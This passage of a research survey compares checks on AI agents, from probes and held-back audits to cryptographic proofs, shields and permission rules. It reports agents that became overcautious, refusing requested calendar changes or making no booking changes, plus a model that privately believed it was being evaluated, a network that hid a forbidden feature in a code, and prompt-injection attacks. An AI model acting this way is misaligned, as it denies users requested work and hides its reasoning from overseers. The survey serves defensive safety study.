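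A developer who does train on the score can update the probe or direction that the filter reads as the model changes. This improved behaviour in experiments by Fel and colleagues and by Libon and colleagues, although frequent updates caused one small network to represent a forbidden feature in a hidden code. The updated probe or direction is still part of training, so it can't also serve as an independent check on the result.

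That check has to come from a second reader that the developer holds back, and from tests of behaviour. A held-back test works only if its contents stay unknown. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) show this for model audits in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*. They assume a dishonest company sees the audit data before it settles on a model. The company designs its training data so that ordinary, honest training produces a model that passes the audit and fails elsewhere. In one case the model was over 99% accurate on the audit data and less than 30% accurate on new cases from the same distribution. Standard statistical comparisons of the training and audit data did not detect this.

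Luck and colleagues reviewed nine published methods for certifying confidential models and judged six of them at least partly vulnerable. They propose reversing the order so that the company first makes a cryptographic commitment, which fixes the model without revealing it, and the auditor then tests the model on data independent of both the model and its training. Once the company has learned much of a test set, the auditor can't safely reuse it. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues similarly concluded that an auditor's expectations give no protection if the company knows them.

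The same order makes sense for an agent. The people who maintain a filter could freeze a version, then write new tests that swap the names of two hotels or change an applicant's gender. The rarer a fault is, the more tests they need. To have a 95% chance of seeing a fault at least once, they need 299 independent cases if it affects 1% of decisions, and about 3,000 if it affects 0.1%.

A held-back reader could also be a tool that describes a model's internal activity in words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to turn activations into text and another to turn the text back into activations. They rewarded the pair based on how well the second model recovered the original activations. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool uncovered cases in which the model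 believed it was being evaluated but did not say so, and the researchers confirmed their findings with other methods.

However, this training doesn't explicitly reward faithful descriptions. The two models cooperate much as Merlin and Arthur do, with no Morgana to penalize a private code. The descriptions did become more informative during training, so they don't usually turn into a useless code, but the reward doesn't rule that out for any particular description.

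Anthropic runs monitors based on such tools, but its interpretability team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence (Lindsey 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). They are increasingly needed because newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning. For now, such a tool seems better suited to finding suspicious cases for further tests than to approving actions by itself.

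### Proof that the explanation is genuine

A vendor that supplies explanations for its own model may compute them on a different model or choose favourable settings. Cryptography can prevent both. In *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025), a bank commits to a model and to the settings of LIME. With each decision, the bank gives the customer a zero-knowledge proof that it ran LIME correctly on the committed model, which reveals nothing else about the model.

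The system also prevents the bank from choosing LIME's random samples. The bank commits to one random number in advance, the customer sends another, and their sum determines the samples. The bank therefore can't exploit unstable attributions by rerunning LIME privately until it gets a convenient explanation.

The tests used random forests and neural networks with two layers of 16 units. For ordinary LIME, the bank took up to a minute and a half to generate a proof, and the customer took about 0.12 seconds to check it. A variant that explains the nearest point where the decision changes took almost five minutes. These networks are tiny compared with a language model, so the figures don't show that such proofs would be practical for an agent that makes many tool calls.

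A valid proof does not show that LIME gave the right explanation. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that an owner can train a biased model to have innocuous explanations, commit to it, and produce a valid proof for every explanation. They suggest adding a proof that the training was honest. But in Luck and colleagues' attack, the training was honest and only the data were forged, so a proof of training would also need some guarantee about the data.

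An alternative is to prove something about the decision itself. The certificate in Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *FairProof*, applies to one person x*, and guarantees for every other input x that

if the non-sensitive features of x and x* differ by at most ε, then f(x) = f(x*)

The sensitive features, such as gender, may take any value. A positive ε therefore means that changing the person's gender would not have changed the decision, even if the other features also changed slightly. An attribution only approximates this test of a single decision.

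Generating a certificate took 1.17 minutes on average for the German credit data. To save time, the system proves a conservative value of ε, so a fair decision may get a weaker certificate than is warranted. The system certifies each decision made in use, not just those in a fixed audit set, and Luck and colleagues rate it as resilient to forged training data. It can still miss proxies, because a feature such as part-time work counts as non-sensitive unless somebody lists it as sensitive. The method requires a network small enough to analyse geometrically.

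### Judging the action instead

Some filters avoid the whole problem of faithfulness because they never look at the agent's reasons. One type is a shield, which calculates how dangerous each available action is and blocks those above a limit. Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define the risk of taking action a in state s, with h steps to go, as

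risk(s, a, h) = Σ over s′ of P(s′ | s, a) · risk(s′, h − 1)

P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to state s′. The last term is the lowest probability of a violation that any policy could achieve starting from s′. The shield allows the action if the action's risk is at most a chosen threshold.

Suppose a car that keeps its speed has a 90% chance of reaching a state with a remaining risk of 2%, and a 10% chance of reaching one with a remaining risk of 50%. The risk of keeping its speed is 0.9 · 2% + 0.1 · 50% = 6.8%, so a shield with a 5% threshold makes the car brake.

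Changing the agent's weights can't change the shield's verdict, because the formula for it doesn't include the agent's policy. The agent also can't influence the explanations that Rieder and colleagues add, because they describe why the shield blocked an action, not why the agent chose it.

The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the world model that supplies the probabilities. If the model in the example assigns the dangerous state a probability of 2% instead of 10%, the calculated risk falls to 3.0% and the shield lets the car continue. The designers must also define violations correctly. That may be feasible for a car on a simple road, but nobody has a reliable model of everything that could follow from an email.

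Optimization can also use up whatever risk the threshold allows. The formula assumes the agent will act as safely as possible after the current step. Suppose an agent repeatedly takes an action with a 5% chance of immediate harm and no later risk. The shield approves every step, but over 20 steps the chance of harm reaches 64%. An agent that gets more reward from risky actions would have a reason to do this. A threshold of zero would prevent it, but would also block every action the model can't show to be completely safe.

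Explicit permission rules are more practical for agents that use software tools. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes some test environments for customer-service agents in which the tools carry out any correctly formatted call, including one that cancels a non-refundable booking. The policy exists only as text the agent is supposed to follow, and no error appears when the agent breaks it. A rule outside the agent can check each call before the tool runs.

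Rules can do part of an explanation filter's job if they record where information came from. One banking rule refuses a payment unless the user named the recipient or the recipient appears in earlier account records. This stops many payments to planted account numbers and doesn't require attribution. But it would also refuse the payment in the opening example, even if the bill is genuine, because the account number is new.

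Writing such rules by hand is slow. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) uses a language model to translate written policies into formal rules, which a separate program applies. *ActGov* (2026) adds a formal check, before deployment, that a new set of rules preserves certain security properties. The check covers only the properties someone specified. *ToolGuardian* (2026) cautions that a deterministic rule engine may still apply an incorrect or incomplete policy.

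*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) measured the effect of such mistakes. It used a language model to turn policies into rules for the AgentDojo benchmark, then checked the rules automatically for structural defects. Without one of these checks, attacks got through the rules in 14.3%, 2.1% and 7.3% of cases in three of the task groups. Even with the checks, the rules reduced completion of harmless tasks by 76 percentage points in the chat group. The reductions in travel and banking were 5.0 and 8.3 points, too small to distinguish from chance with 20 and 16 tasks.

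### Training agents on the verdicts of rules

*Policy-Verified Self-Training* (Yu, October 2026) tested what happens when the verdicts of such rules become a training signal. Yu had an 8-billion-parameter language model attempt AgentDojo tasks, many of them under attack, and applied the rules to every recorded tool call. Yu first trained the model on its own successful runs without forbidden calls, then on pairs of runs to prefer such a run over one that ended in a forbidden call. For comparison, Yu also trained versions with other kinds of rejected runs, and tested every version on new tasks without the filter.

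| Rejected runs in training | Runs with a forbidden call | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 37.2% | 12.4% | 35.5% |
| Failures without a forbidden call | 31.9% | 6.5% | 41.0% |
| Any failures | 20.2% | 1.2% | 45.1% |
| Runs in which the attack succeeded | 22.0% | 0.4% | 40.2% |
| Runs with a forbidden call | 10.3% | 0.5% | 39.9% |

The first column of results can't rule out gaming, because the rules that produced it also produced the training signal. The second column is better evidence because it comes from the benchmark's own record of whether the attacker succeeded, which the last version did not use in training. Both measures fell sharply, so the agent does not seem to have learned to carry out the attacker's goals through gaps in the rules. Forbidden calls also fell from 37.7% of runs to 11.0% on a type of attack that the agent had not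 trained on.

Part of the improvement came from the trained agent avoiding the guarded tools. On the travel tasks, it stopped creating calendar events, even when the user had asked for one. Its success on travel tasks that required a change to the user's data fell from 64.3% to zero. This drop was not visible in the overall average because results on office tasks improved.

Errors in the rules contributed to the problem. In 71 successful training runs the agent made a call that the rules forbade, but in 26 of these the user had requested the forbidden action. The agent therefore never saw those actions among its good examples. Yu recommends first replaying runs of the untrained model through the rules to find legitimate actions that they refuse. More examples of permitted use may also help, but the 25 legitimate uses of the travel calendar in the training data were not enough by themselves.

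The most extreme case came from a separate benchmark of airline customer service. After training on rule violations, one agent made no changes to any booking in 60 simulated conversations. It had no violations and completed 31.7% of its tasks, compared with 40.0% for the model it started from and 21.7% for the untrained model. It could complete tasks this way because doing nothing is correct whenever the customer's booking should stay as it is.

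Neither agent was gaming by the definition used for explanation filters, because the forbidden behaviour did become less common. But a filter's pass rate doesn't show whether an agent is complying usefully or doing nothing, so the keepers also have to count how often the agent takes permitted actions.

The study is only a mild test of optimization. The main version trained on 113 pairs of runs, far less than a frontier model's reinforcement learning, which might find gaps that this training missed. Yu's team had also written the policies with the benchmark's attacks in mind, and the rules allow some harmful actions, such as an unrequested payment to someone the user has paid before. It therefore makes sense to keep the filter active after training. The filter intervened in 8.8% of runs after training, down from 39.2% before.

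### The designs side by side

Permission rules and shields suit harms that can be described by the action and its circumstances. They can't replace a check on what a decision depends on when the same action is acceptable for one reason but not for another, as in hiring. A developer could use both kinds of filter and keep a third check out of training. The table compares the designs by the premise each one targets.

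| Design | Premise attacked | Main evidence | Main cost | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic queries (gLIME) | Room | Exposed hidden bias more often on two of three data sets | A good generator and access to real data | Misleading zeros that occur even with realistic inputs |
| Merlin-Arthur classifier | Room and payoff | Proved bound; hiding sex cut accuracy to 45% | A specially trained classifier | Proxies, unknown κ, complex actions |
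| Re-running the agent (AttriGuard, CausalArmor) | Room | Fixed attacks on AgentDojo succeeded less than 1% of the time | Extra model runs and some lost tasks | Preferences in the agent's weights; agents trained to pass |
| Score kept out of training | Reach | Mostly theoretical arguments | Loss of a training signal | Selection among versions, retries, accidental exposure |
| Reader refreshed during training | Reach | Better behaviour than with a fixed probe | New measurements throughout training | Hidden codes; no independent check |
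| Held-back reader and new behavioural tests | Persistence | Changing one input exposed the biased loan model | New test cases for each version | Rare faults and untested situations |
| Proof of the explanation (ExpProof) | None directly; it prevents substitution | Cryptographic proof, tested on very small models | Up to 1.5 minutes per decision with ordinary LIME | Models trained to have innocuous explanations |
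| Proof of the decision (FairProof) | Room, for listed features | Certificate that gender did not change the decision | About a minute per decision on a small network | Proxies and large models |
| Shield | Room, for modelled harms | Formal limit on the risk of each action | An accurate world model | Errors in the model; risk that adds up over many steps |
| Permission rules | Room, for listed harms | Training on verdicts cut successful attacks from 12.4% to 0.5% | Up to 76 points fewer harmless tasks completed | Missing rules, inactivity, bad reasons for permitted actions |
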